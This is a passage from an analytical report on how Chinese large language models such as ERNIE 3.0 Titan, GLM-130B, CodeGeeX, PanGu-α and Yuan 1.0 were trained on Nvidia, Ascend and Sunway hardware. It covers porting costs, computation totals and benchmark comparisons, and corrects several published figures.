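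Five months later, engineers from Baidu and Peng Cheng did join the two clusters. In *Nebula-I*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on 8 of Baidu's V100s and 64 of the laboratory's Ascend 910s at the same time. They call it the first work, to their knowledge, to properly introduce collaborative training over cloud clusters. Several of them had also worked on Titan or on PaddlePaddle's distributed training, so they probably would not have written this if Titan, with its 260 billion parameters, had already been trained that way.

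Their model was also much smaller, with 550 million parameters. They chose a training method that needs very little communication. A smaller model, the generator, ran on the V100s and replaced some words in each text. The main model, the discriminator, ran on the Ascends and learned to detect the replacements. Only the numbers identifying the tokens had to be sent from Baidu to Shenzhen, and no gradients were sent back. For a batch of 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens, that is about 4 MB if each number takes four bytes.

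The connections between the clusters in these experiments carried at most 170 or 60 megabits per second. Titan could not have used such a link for a joined run:

| Way of joining the clusters | Data to send in one training step | Time at 170 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| *Nebula-I*: word numbers only | 4 MB | 0.2 seconds |
| Titan with some of the layers at each site | 26 GB of activations in each direction | 20 minutes |
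| Titan with complete copies at both sites | 520 GB of gradients | 6.8 hours |

The figures for Titan assume 16-bit numbers, no compression and the same batch of 2,048 sequences. At peak speed, 1,920 Ascends would take about 3.3 seconds to do the arithmetic for one such step. The two sites would have needed a connection of more than 400 gigabits per second to exchange the gradients in ten seconds. Compression would not have closed a gap this large. In a translation experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the strongest compression of activations and gradients made each step about five times as fast but lowered the quality of the translations. Baidu and the laboratory may have had a better connection for Titan, but none of the papers mentions one.

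Differences in speed between the processors would have been another obstacle. Xiang's team had to assign eight Ascends to each V100 to keep both kinds of chip busy. This ratio does not measure their relative speed, because the Ascends had the larger model to train and the team did not separate the effect of model size from that of chip speed. Going from 8 to 64 Ascends raised throughput only 4.34 times. The team also tested whether a run across sites still converged, but that test used only V100s, at Baidu and in Shenzhen, and covered only the last 2,000 of 90,000 steps. Large runs on mixed chips remained a research problem for years. *H2*, a paper on training with more than 1,000 chips from several makers, names differences in software stacks, operators and communication libraries as obstacles.

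Public statements about Titan emphasized Shenzhen's role. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu presented the model at its launch on 8 December 2021 as the product of the laboratory's Cloud Brain II and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, according to Synced's *Peng Cheng Laboratory & Baidu Release PCL-BAIDU Wenxin* (2021), which does not mention the V100s. The laboratory describes the model on its code platform as a joint development with Baidu.

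Titan was much more likely trained in separate runs or phases than in a single run using both kinds of chip at once, though none of this proves it. The label "Same as GPUs" suggests that the engineers had planned the 260-billion-parameter model for V100s before they adapted it to the Ascend. They may have started the training at Baidu and continued it in Shenzhen, or used the V100s mainly for development and trials. Moving a run between the sites would have been easy. A full snapshot of 3.1 terabytes takes less than two days to send even at 170 megabits per second, and PaddlePaddle could load it on either kind of chip once the weights had been converted to the new layout. The Ascends could therefore have done anything from a short final phase to nearly all of Titan's training.

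## What it costs to move training to another processor

Baidu could adapt Titan to the Ascend by changing PaddlePaddle, its own framework. Most research groups depend on a framework that someone else maintains and use whatever chips they can get. Three Chinese projects of 2022, all involving researchers from Tsinghua University, show how such groups fared on domestic processors: the language model GLM-130B, the code-writing model CodeGeeX, and BaGuaLu on the Sunway supercomputer.

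### GLM-130B on four platforms

GLM-130B is an open model for Chinese and English with 130 billion parameters. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *GLM-130B* that the Tsinghua team conceived it in December 2021 but found no organisation willing to pay for such a large project and give the result away. A small donation of GPU time in January allowed only test runs. In March, the team was still short of computing power but got the chance to try several other machines, which used Huawei's Ascend 910, the DCU accelerator from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, Nvidia GPUs and the Sunway supercomputer's own processors.

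Tsinghua KEG's GLM-130B team had to adapt its training code to each of four platforms because their underlying operators differ. It got the code running on all four, which it calls "frankly, a surprising achievement". The team's announcement, *GLM-130B* (2022), lists all four as supported for training and for running the finished model. Neither the announcement nor the account quoted above gives a training speed for the Chinese platforms, so "supported" may mean only that the code ran there.

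On 26 April the Beijing startup Zhipu.AI offered the team 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100s each. Training began ten days later and lasted until 3 July. Zhipu seems to have been the first sponsor to offer enough computing time for the whole run, and its servers used Nvidia chips, so the choice of Nvidia doesn't show that the domestic chips had failed.

The team then fitted the model to those servers. It chose 130 billion parameters because the weights, at 260 GB, fit in the 320 GB of memory on one A100 server. It used sequences of 2,048 tokens because the A100's matrix operators ran fastest on that shape. It also planned nine layers for each of eight pipeline stages, then removed one layer from each end to make room for the embeddings, which left 70 layers. Moving this design to another chip would mean either keeping dimensions chosen for the A100 or training a different model.

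### Which problems came from the chips

Zeng, Liu and colleagues published a month-by-month list of what went wrong. They rarely name the machine, but the dates and remedies are often enough to identify the cause.

| Problem | Probable source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training much slower than expected | Platform | Element-wise operators were slow on long vectors |
| Too little memory per processor | Platform | The team needed many pipeline stages and batches of up to 12,000 sequences |
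| Jobs failed to start on more than 2,000 nodes | Platform | New network settings in Linux raised the limit to 6,000 |
| Attention scores too large for 16-bit numbers | Model size and number format | The remedy dates from the work on A100s |
| Very large gradients in the input embeddings | Model size | Other teams had similar instability with models of this size |
| Inputs paired with the wrong labels | Team's own code | Pipeline stages used different random seeds |
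| Restarted runs did not continue correctly | Team's own code | The data loader did not save its random state |

Element-wise operators, such as activation functions and vector addition, process each number separately. A forecast based only on the chip's peak speed for matrix multiplication leaves out the time these operators take.

The memory problem arises in the pipeline. The team cites a rule of thumb that a pipeline with p stages needs at least 4p portions per batch to keep idle time low. With d copies of the model and one sequence per portion, the batch must contain at least

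4 × p × d

sequences. The A100 cluster ran 24 copies with eight stages each, so the minimum was 768. The team used 4,224, and idle time was only 3.8% of the total. Processors with less memory need more stages per copy, and slower processors have to be more numerous to finish in the same time. By the same rule, 60 copies with 50 stages each would need 12,000 sequences per batch, the size at which the team saw training suffer. Running fewer copies would have reduced the batch but left much of the machine unused.

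The trouble with precision arose as the model grew and some attention scores exceeded 65,504, the largest number in the 16-bit format FP16. This had little to do with Chinese chips. The team solved the problem by using 32 bits to calculate softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, and recorded this success in May or June, after it had moved to the A100s.

The A100 also supports BF16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range than FP16, which BLOOM's developers used. Zeng, Liu and colleagues decided against BF16 because it took about 15% more memory in their tests and because chips such as the V100 do not support it. Although they trained on Nvidia's chips, they accepted FP16's greater risk of instability so that people could train and run the model on many kinds of hardware.

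Hardware failed on GPUs as well as on the domestic platforms. The January tests on donated GPUs had frequent random failures, and similar failures stopped the final run on A100s "numerous times."

### CodeGeeX on 1,536 Ascends

While GLM-130B was training on A100s, members of the same Tsinghua group were training a smaller model on Ascends. The model, described in *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023), has 13 billion parameters and writes programs in 23 languages. They trained it between April and June 2022 on 1,536 Ascend 910s, using MindSpore 1.7.

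The model has 39 ordinary layers and a query layer on top, the same arrangement as the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α. That design already ran on the Ascend, which probably saved the team much of the porting work. The team split each copy of the model across the eight processors of one server and ran 192 copies, so it didn't need pipeline parallelism.

The weights were in FP16, but the team used 32-bit numbers for softmax and for layer normalisation, which rescales the values passing through each layer. The GLM-130B team had found the same remedy for softmax on Nvidia chips. For the activation function, Zheng's team used an approximation called FastGELU, which runs faster on the Ascend:

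FastGELU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−1.702|x|)) × e^(0.851(x − |x|))

Both exponents are always zero or negative, so neither exponential can exceed 1 and overflow a 16-bit number. (The paper prints the last factor under the fraction line, which would give wrong results for negative x.)

The first version of the program was slow. The team sped it up by merging small operators, such as the activation function and the matrix multiplication next to it. The team also rewrote layer normalisation to use several of the chip's cores, which implies that the original version used only one. A MindSpore tool called Auto Tune then searched for the fastest implementation of each matrix multiplication.

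| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences per batch | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Time per step | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Tokens per day | 24.2 billion | 54.3 billion |
| Utilisation, by the 6 × N × D rule | About 6% | About 12% |

The percentages in the last row follow from the tokens per day and a peak speed of 256 TFLOP/s per chip. Zheng and colleagues describe the gain in throughput as 224%, but the new speed is 2.24 times the old one, an increase of 124%. They also report a threefold gain per processor, which is hard to reconcile with a 2.24-fold overall gain on the same number of processors, 1,536.

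Even after tuning, CodeGeeX's utilisation was far below the 32.5% that Zeng, Liu and colleagues report for GLM-130B on A100s. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chips, because CodeGeeX's layers are less than half as wide as GLM-130B's and the team cut them into eight slices instead of four. Each processor therefore multiplied much smaller matrices, which is less efficient on any accelerator.

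CodeGeeX took two months to train, although its 850 billion tokens would take 16 days to process at the tuned speed and 35 days at the original one. Its 213,000 steps averaged about 4 million tokens each, close to the size of the smaller batch, so the team probably used the slower configuration for most of the run. Even at 15 seconds per step, they would take only 37 days. Interruptions, tests and restarts may explain the other three weeks, but the paper does not account for that time.

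CodeGeeX's training averaged about 3% of its processors' peak speed over 60 days, and by the same calculation GLM-130B's averaged about 26% over 58 days. GLM-130B, on A100s, thus kept about four-fifths of its measured speed, while CodeGeeX, on Ascends, averaged about a quarter of its tuned speed. Zheng and colleagues attribute "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges" to how new the Ascend and MindSpore were compared with Nvidia's GPUs and PyTorch, even though Huawei was one of the three organisations behind the paper.

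Most people who wanted to use CodeGeeX had Nvidia cards, so the team also wrote a PyTorch version. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers reduced the model's memory use from 26.9 GB to 14.7 GB, which fits on a single RTX 3090 gaming card.

### BaGuaLu on the Sunway supercomputer

The BaGuaLu team, from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab, moved much further from ordinary AI hardware. They used the New Generation Sunway supercomputer in Wuxi, which has Chinese-designed processors intended for scientific computing. According to Ding and Xiao, it reaches about one exaFLOP/s despite its rather dated 14 nm chips. The team used 96,000 nodes, each with a 390-core processor, or 37.4 million cores in total.

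A mixture-of-experts model suits such a machine because the experts work independently. The team placed different experts on different nodes and gave every node a copy of the remaining layers. At each layer with experts, every node sends its tokens to the nodes that hold the right experts and receives the results, an exchange called an all-to-all. This arrangement lets the number of parameters grow with the number of nodes. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 174 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 petabytes in total but only 29 GB per node.

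The drawback of spreading experts across nodes is that any node may have to send data to any other, and the whole machine waits for the node with the busiest experts. Uneven demand also makes memory use hard to predict. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes a later system for more than 10,000 GPUs, addresses these fluctuations in memory use.

In their 2022 conference paper, BaGuaLu's developers report a speed of just over one exaFLOP/s in mixed precision for a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and say the system could handle 174 trillion. South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first brain scale AI model* (2022) wrongly reported that the team had trained a model of the larger size, and put the machine on a par with the American supercomputer Frontier. Frontier was ranked on a test with 64-bit numbers, which are much slower to process than those in mixed precision,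 so the two speeds are not comparable.

BaGuaLu is best understood as a demonstration of a training system. Its table entry in Ding and Xiao's survey has no benchmark result or figure for total computation. It lists 14.5 trillion parameters and describes 174 trillion as a size the system was "able to train", although the survey's text refers to a trained model of that larger size. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the related WuDao project, said in an interview, *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), that his team had run a model with 100 trillion parameters the previous June to prove that they could, but had not trained it to convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement.

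The machine was fast enough for a full training run. At one exaFLOP/s, it would have needed less than four days to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training required. A useful model would also have needed enough good text, a training method that remained stable at that size, and exclusive use of a national supercomputer for much longer than a test requires.

### What WuDao 2.0 ran on

The interview also provides evidence about the hardware BAAI used for the 1.75-trillion-parameter model in its WuDao 2.0 release. Asked whether the team was training on the Sunway supercomputer, Tang said yes, and added that models with 10 billion or 100 billion parameters used "a normal architecture". That fits the record for CogView, which was trained on V100s. There is no paper on the largest model, so Tang's answer is the best evidence that it was trained on Sunway. It would be a fourth case of training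 without Nvidia chips, since Ding and Xiao's table has no separate entry for it.

WuDao 2.0 needed much less arithmetic than its size suggests. Tsinghua KEG reports that it extended a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. If each token went to one expert per layer, the model used about 4.8 billion parameters per token, less than 3% of the number GPT-3 used.

Du (2021) reported in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that FastMoE, the team's software for mixture-of-experts models, allowed WuDao to train on both supercomputers and ordinary GPUs. The team published the code for FastMoE, which works with PyTorch, but Tang said that some of the code for the supercomputer remained unpublished and would not run on a normal computer.

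### Why programs stay with Nvidia

On Nvidia GPUs, the operators a PyTorch program calls rely on CUDA, even though the program itself doesn't specify a chip. A new accelerator needs its own version of every operator the program calls, and each version must support the right number format and run fast enough on the tensor shapes involved. The program stops if an operator is missing, and even one slow operator can slow down the whole model.

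Researchers add to this dependence when they write their own operators. The GLM-130B team spent two months rewriting the model in C++ with an Nvidia library called FasterTransformer. The rewritten model generated text seven to eight times as fast as the standard PyTorch version of BLOOM, a somewhat larger model, on the same A100 server. That work is of little use on an Ascend processor. According to TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy*, CUDA has tied developers to Nvidia for nearly two decades, and Nvidia has blocked attempts to use translation software to run CUDA programs on other companies' GPUs.

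Two chips can also give different answers to the same calculation when neither has made a mistake. In FP16, the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 2,048 is 2. A chip that adds 1 to 2,048 twice rounds the result back to 2,048 each time, while one that adds the two 1s first gets 2,050. Each accelerator splits up its sums in its own way, so small differences appear at every step and can build up over thousands of steps. An engineer who has moved a model to a new chip therefore has to judge whether a difference in results comes from normal rounding or a fault.

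Debugging is harder on a new platform. When training diverges on a well-tested GPU and framework, the engineer can usually suspect the new code first. On a new chip, the cause may also be an operator, the compiler or the communication library. In April 2022 the GLM-130B team ran one trial for a week before it diverged. The cause was mismatched random seeds, an error that would have done the same damage on any processor.

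The weights of a finished model are the easiest part to move, because they are only tables of numbers. A converter has to rename the tables and rearrange any that the training software split among processors. The new program must then perform the same calculations as the old one. CodeGeeX, for example, uses FastGELU, which differs from the exact GELU activation function by up to about 0.02, so a PyTorch version should use FastGELU too. Continuing to train a model is harder, because the backward pass, the optimiser state and the communication between chips must also work on the new platform.

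Much of the necessary knowledge is held by specialists and not written down. Tsinghua's PACMAN group, which specialises in parallel computing and compilers, helped the GLM-130B team get its first runs working, and the team credits its partners for "tremendous help" with the other platforms. Du attributes WuDao's fast progress partly to members who had worked on national supercomputing projects. A laboratory without such contacts would have had to hire or train such specialists before it could use the same machines.

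### PyTorch on the Ascend today

In 2021 and 2022 Huawei's main answer to this dependence was MindSpore, a complete alternative to PyTorch. This meant Huawei didn't have to adapt someone else's framework, but researchers had to rewrite their programs to use it. Huawei has since put much more effort into letting people keep using PyTorch.

Huawei also opened CANN, the layer below the framework, to outside developers. Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported the decision in August. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech one of Huawei's chairmen gave in September, set a deadline of the end of that year for opening the version that serves the 910B and 910C. Huawei also formed a technical steering committee for CANN and said it would contribute its Ascend features directly to PyTorch and other open projects, including Triton, a language for writing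 fast operators; vLLM, which runs finished models; and verl, which trains models by reinforcement learning.

By February 2026, Huawei said it had finished opening CANN, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). The company put the number of Ascend developers at 4 million. At a developer conference in May, it said it had opened more than 50 code repositories and 800 operators, according to Zhang's *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* (2026). In August, Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026) reported that Huawei had released the foundation of its compiler and a version of Triton for the Ascend.

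Access to the source code would have helped with some of the difficulties of 2022. An outside team can now find out why an operator is slow, fix it and share the fix without waiting for Huawei. With PyTorch and Triton, the team can also keep more of its existing program. But someone still has to write and tune the operators for each new chip. Huawei's August release, for example, included changes for the Ascend 950, which is newer than the 910 series.

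Other Chinese companies are investing in PyTorch. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the chipmaker Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the framework, as Platinum members, and Ant Group joined as a Gold member. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) announced the memberships at a PyTorch conference where Huawei gave a keynote.

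MindSpore and PaddlePaddle remain in use. In slides from April 2026, Huawei (2026) still lists MindSpore beside CANN in its AI ecosystem, and Baidu's guide for ERNIE 4.5 covers training with PaddlePaddle on Ascend servers. It is unclear how much of the training on Ascend now uses each framework. But a group that starts with a PyTorch program now usually tries it first with Huawei's PyTorch support and looks for operators that are missing or slow. In 2022, the usual first step would have been to rewrite the program in MindSpore.

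## How much computation the models received and how well they performed

By the published totals, Inspur gave Yuan 1.0 more training computation than OpenAI gave GPT-3. Wu and colleagues list 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days for Yuan and 3,640 for GPT-3. The two figures aren't comparable, because they count different operations. The calculation for Yuan is

8 × 180 billion tokens × 245.73 billion parameters ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹) = 4,095

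The factor of 8 includes recomputation, while OpenAI's total for GPT-3 uses a factor of 6. The lower factor is better for comparing models, since repeating the forward pass doesn't improve the model. With a factor of 6, Yuan's total drops to about 3,070, or 84% of GPT-3's, because Yuan has 40% more parameters but was trained on 40% fewer tokens.

### How many tokens PanGu-α processed

The usual figure for PanGu-α, 796 petaFLOP/s-days, also comes from Wu's paper on Yuan. Zeng and colleagues, who built PanGu-α, published neither a total for computation nor one for tokens. Wu's group used the same formula with a rounded size of 200 billion parameters, so their token count must have been

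796.3 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (8 × 200 billion) = 43 billion

With PanGu-α's exact size of 207 billion parameters and 6 operations per parameter per token, training on 43 billion tokens comes to about 620 petaFLOP/s-days, a sixth of GPT-3's total. Wu's group don't explain where they got the figure of 43 billion. They may have read it off the PanGu-α team's graph of training loss, whose token axis ends at 70 billion.

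It is easy to arrive at a much higher number by misreading PanGu-α's training settings. These list 130,000 steps next to the number 2,048, and another 130,000 steps next to the number 1,024. If those numbers were sequences per batch, with 1,024 tokens in each sequence, the total would be

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 = 409 billion tokens

The column counts Ascend processors, and the change from 2,048 to 1,024 is the team's switch to half the machine. Reading these numbers as batch sizes would mean that PanGu-α received 1.6 times as much computation as GPT-3. It would also give the 13-billion-parameter version 88 billion tokens, which doesn't fit on the graph either. PanGu-α's batch size is unpublished. Huawei's documentation for Ascend users lists the batch sizes of GPT-3, BLOOM and other large models but leaves PanGu-α's blank.

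One table in the PanGu-α paper conflicts with 43 billion. It lists how many times the model went through each source of text during training, such as 0.85 times for Common Crawl and 3.65 times for the public datasets. Multiplying these numbers by the size of each source gives a total of 318 billion tokens. However, the table also lists each source's share of the training mix, and the two columns are inconsistent. The entries for books imply a total of 104 billion tokens, while those for the public datasets imply 920 billion. At least one column must be wrong, so the table doesn't establish how many tokens the model was trained on.

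As another check, the next table shows how long training would take on 2,048 Ascend 910s at three levels of utilisation, with the computation calculated by the 6 × N × D rule.

| Utilisation | 43 billion tokens | 409 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, CodeGeeX's average over its whole run | 39 days | 374 days |
| 12%, CodeGeeX after tuning | 10 days | 93 days |
| 30%, slightly below GLM-130B on A100s | 4 days | 37 days |

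The real run took a third to a half longer than this, because the team used only 1,024 processors for the second half of the steps. It also had to fit into about 110 days, because the training text includes web pages from December 2020 and the finished model summarised a news article dated 21 April 2021. To process 409 billion tokens in that time, the team would have needed at least 14% utilisation throughout, more than CodeGeeX reached on the same chip a year later. For 43 billion tokens, less than 2% would have been enough. The time limit makes the higher token count unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

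About 43 billion tokens is therefore the best estimate, mainly because of the graph. Over 260,000 steps, that gives an average batch of only about 160 sequences, or ten for each of the 16 copies of the model. A pipeline with 16 stages and ten sequences is idle for 1.5 times (15/10) as long as it works. With recomputation as well, utilisation could not have exceeded about 30% while all 2,048 processors were in use. A batch of 2,048 sequences would have raised that limit to about 67%, so estimates of PanGu-α's efficiency that assume such a batch are too high.

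### Corrections to the survey's totals

The two examples in Ding and Xiao's survey, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, do not support its conclusion that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3 in training computation. Yuan's total includes the repeated forward pass. The survey gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days for Titan, but this is GPT-3's total, slightly rounded, because it is based on the 28-day estimate that Sun and colleagues made for a model like GPT-3. The survey's table lists a different figure for Titan, 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 486 petaFLOP/s-days, without a derivation. Titan's actual total is unknown because Sun and colleagues give no token count.

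The survey makes the opposite mistake with GLM-130B. Its table lists 96 A100s for two months and 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. Zeng, Liu and colleagues actually used 96 eight-GPU servers, which raises the survey's figure eightfold to 3.7 × 10²³. The number of tokens gives a better total, because it requires no assumption about speed:

6 × 130 billion × 400 billion = 3.12 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 3,610 petaFLOP/s-days, or 99% of GPT-3's total. A Chinese model in the survey therefore matched GPT-3 in computation, although the table lists it at a seventh of GPT-3's level.

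The table also has a much larger error for ERNIE 3.0, Titan's 10-billion-parameter predecessor. It lists 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a training length of 375 billion tokens, but training on those tokens alone would take about 2.25 × 10²² FLOP, more than 9,000 times as much.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | PetaFLOP/s-days by 6 × N × D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 | 1.7 |
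| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3,610 | 3.1 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245.7 billion | 180 billion | 3,070 | 0.7 |
| CodeGeeX | 13 billion | 850 billion | 770 | 65 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | About 43 billion | About 620 | 0.2 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| CPM-2 | 11 and 198 billion | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

CodeGeeX has a sixteenth as many parameters as PanGu-α but received about a quarter more computation, on fewer chips of the same type.

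### PanGu-α's results

The PanGu-α team measured how well the model predicts text it has not seen, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means that the uncertainty about each token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The 2.6-billion-parameter version scored 19.33, the 13-billion version 17.69 and the full model 15.59.

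The full model's lead is only partly due to its size. It also trained far more on the kind of text used for validation. The team took the validation text from Common Crawl, which made up 63% of the full model's training mix but only 10% of the mix for the two smaller versions.

The training losses of all three versions were still falling when training ended, and the team describes the models as under-trained. The team doesn't say why it stopped training, but Ding and Xiao take the early stop as evidence that computing power was short.

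The team tested the two smaller versions on a range of Chinese tasks, both with solved examples in the input (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot). The 13-billion-parameter version beat the 2.6-billion-parameter one on every task that required writing an answer, but did worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one such test, with six to twelve examples, it scored 46.2%, against 51.2% for the smaller version.

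There are no such scores for the full model. Peng Cheng Laboratory explained that the model's files took up about a terabyte, that running it was slow and laborious, and that the evaluation was unfinished. The laboratory lists 64 Ascend 910s as the requirement for the full model and eight for the smaller versions. The PanGu-α paper contains samples of the full model's writing and reports that people found about 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and fiction acceptable. It doesn't say how many people judged them or by what standard.

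### Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Wu's group compared Yuan with PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 on two tests. WebQA contains factual questions that the model must answer from memory, and CMRC2018 contains questions about a passage in the input. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping text. All the scores below are zero-shot.

| Model | Parameters | WebQA, exact match / F1 | CMRC2018, exact match / F1 |
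|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 13 billion | 5.1 / 14.5 | 1.5 / 19.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 22.5 / 39.0 | 7.6 / 25.6 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245.7 billion | 30.6 / 50.4 | 5.6 / 49.2 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | 38.0 / 52.6 | 16.6 / 44.2 |

The paper on Yuan calls the first model "PanGu-α", just after a table that lists PanGu-α at 200 billion parameters. But the scores are identical to those the PanGu-α team published for the 13-billion-parameter version, and Sun's group also labels them as scores for that version. Yuan therefore beat a model about a nineteenth of its size, and the comparison did not include the full PanGu-α.

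A model can also score low on a zero-shot test because nothing in the input shows what kind of answer is expected. With eight solved examples in the input, the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α raised its exact match on WebQA from 5.1 to 31.2, slightly above Yuan's zero-shot score. Yuan has a similar weakness on CMRC2018. It has the highest F1 in the table but gives the exact answer less often than the much smaller ERNIE 3.0, probably because it tends to add extra words around the correct ones.

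The scoring method can matter even more. To classify a text, a language model compares the probabilities of the possible labels, and it tends to favour labels that were common in its training text. Wu's group corrected for this by choosing the label with the highest value of

P(label | text) ÷ P(label | blank input)

and by adding synonyms for each label. On product reviews that are either positive or negative, these changes raised Yuan's accuracy from 54.3% to 86.9%. Guessing would score around 50%, so without the correction Yuan would have seemed almost unable to do the task.

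People also tried to tell Yuan's writing from human writing. In 83 completed questionnaires on 24 texts, they were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Most of those interviewed said they had chosen whichever text was better as the human one. The longest texts in the test had about 300 tokens, and Yuan began to repeat itself when asked for more than 1,000 characters.

Sun's group tested Titan on 68 datasets while it was still in training, and described the tested version as insufficiently trained. It beat earlier models on nearly all of the datasets. After fine-tuning, its gains over ERNIE 3.0, which has a 26th as many parameters, were often below one point. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, Titan scored 90.6% and ERNIE 3.0 scored 90.4%. The gains could be much larger in zero-shot tests. On CMRC2017, where the model has to supply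 a missing word, Titan's accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 56.7% for ERNIE 3.0.

GLM-130B later beat Titan on all 12 Chinese zero-shot tasks on which Zeng, Liu and colleagues compared them, although it had half as many parameters and about half of its training text was in English. They report an average lead of 24% on seven tasks and 13% on the other five. The lead was largest on two reading tests, CMRC2018 and DRCD, where GLM-130B scored at least 260% higher. They suggest this may be because GLM-130B was trained to fill in blanks in a text, which resembles answering a question about a passage. If they used Titan's published scores, they were also comparing a finished GLM-130B with an unfinished Titan.

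### Why training losses can't be compared

Wu's group also list final training losses of 1.64 for Yuan, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α, and note that Yuan's is the lowest. Yuan's lower loss doesn't show that it predicts text best, because the loss is an average per token and each model splits text into tokens differently.

Suppose two models predict a passage of 100 Chinese characters equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 1.5. If the second splits it into 60 longer tokens, it makes fewer predictions but each is harder, so its loss per token is 2.5.

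Dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead removes this effect:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

PanGu-α's loss of 2.49 comes to 0.90 bits per byte, at about four bytes per token. Yuan's loss per byte is unknown, but if its tokens were mostly single Chinese characters, which take up three bytes each, its loss of 1.64 would come to 0.79 bits per byte. Yuan's loss would then be 12% lower than PanGu-α's per byte, compared with 34% lower per token.

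The models would also have to predict the same text, since some text is easier to predict. GPT-3's loss was computed mainly on English text, and Yuan's and PanGu-α's each on their own Chinese collection. Zeng, Liu and colleagues meet both conditions by comparing GLM-130B with GPT-3 on the same English texts. GLM-130B's loss is 0.634 bits per byte and GPT-3's is 0.742.

### Too many parameters for the training

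In 2022 Google's DeepMind published a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and a longer training run. DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and looked for the combination of parameters N and tokens D that gave the lowest loss for each amount of computation C. The study found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with as much computation as it had used for its earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as many tokens as Gopher and performed better.

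At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best size for a given amount of computation is

N = √(C ÷ 120)

| Model | Actual parameters and tokens | Best parameters and tokens for the same computation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 51 billion, 1 trillion |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion, 400 billion | 51 billion, 1 trillion |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion, 180 billion | 47 billion, 940 billion |
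| PanGu-α | 207 billion, about 43 billion | 21 billion, 420 billion |

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb from mostly English text, so these sizes are approximate. But PanGu-α had only about a hundredth of that ratio, and differences in language or tokenization can't explain so large a gap. Its corpus of about 250 billion tokens would also have been too small for the best run, unless the team had repeated some of the text.

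Yuan provides a direct test, because Inspur's 13-billion-parameter trial model of the same design received 23 tokens per parameter. The large model received over 11 times as much computation. On the three classification tasks for which Wu's group give corrected zero-shot scores for both, the results are almost the same:

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 245.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 88.1% | 86.9% |
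| News topics | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Scientific subjects | 47.5% | 48.0% |

The large model may have had a bigger advantage in writing or recalling facts, but Wu's group published no scores for the small model on those tasks.

GLM-130B was still improving when its 60 days of training on the A100 servers ended. On MMLU, an English test covering 57 subjects, it roughly matched GPT-3's score of 43.9% after about 300 billion tokens and scored 44.8% after 400 billion. Meta's LLaMA-13B later beat GPT-3 on the same test with less computation. Du et al. (2024) attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

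The teams of 2021 couldn't have known DeepMind's Chinchilla result. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study had recommended putting most additional computation into larger models, and a record number of parameters was also good publicity. Ding and Xiao write that the race for larger models slowed after Chinchilla.

### Whether the chips explain the results

A processor affects a model's quality mainly by determining how many tokens a team can process in the time it has. Apart from rounding differences, two chips that work correctly give the same results for the same model and data. A weak chip should therefore result in a smaller model or one trained on fewer tokens, but a model trained on an excellent chip can still be poor for other reasons.

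The most closely matched models trained on Ascend processors and Nvidia GPUs are, respectively, the 2.6-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α and CPM, a Tsinghua model of the same size trained on V100s. PanGu-α did better on 14 of 16 tasks when the input included examples, and on more than 11 when it didn't. Its developers credit their larger and more varied training data. ERNIE 3.0, also trained on V100s, easily beat PanGu-α's 13-billion version in the zero-shot tests above, but it had processed 375 billion tokens, compared with at most 70 billion for PanGu-α, judging by PanGu-α's graph. Differences in data and training length can explain the first and second results respectively, so neither result is evidence about the chips.

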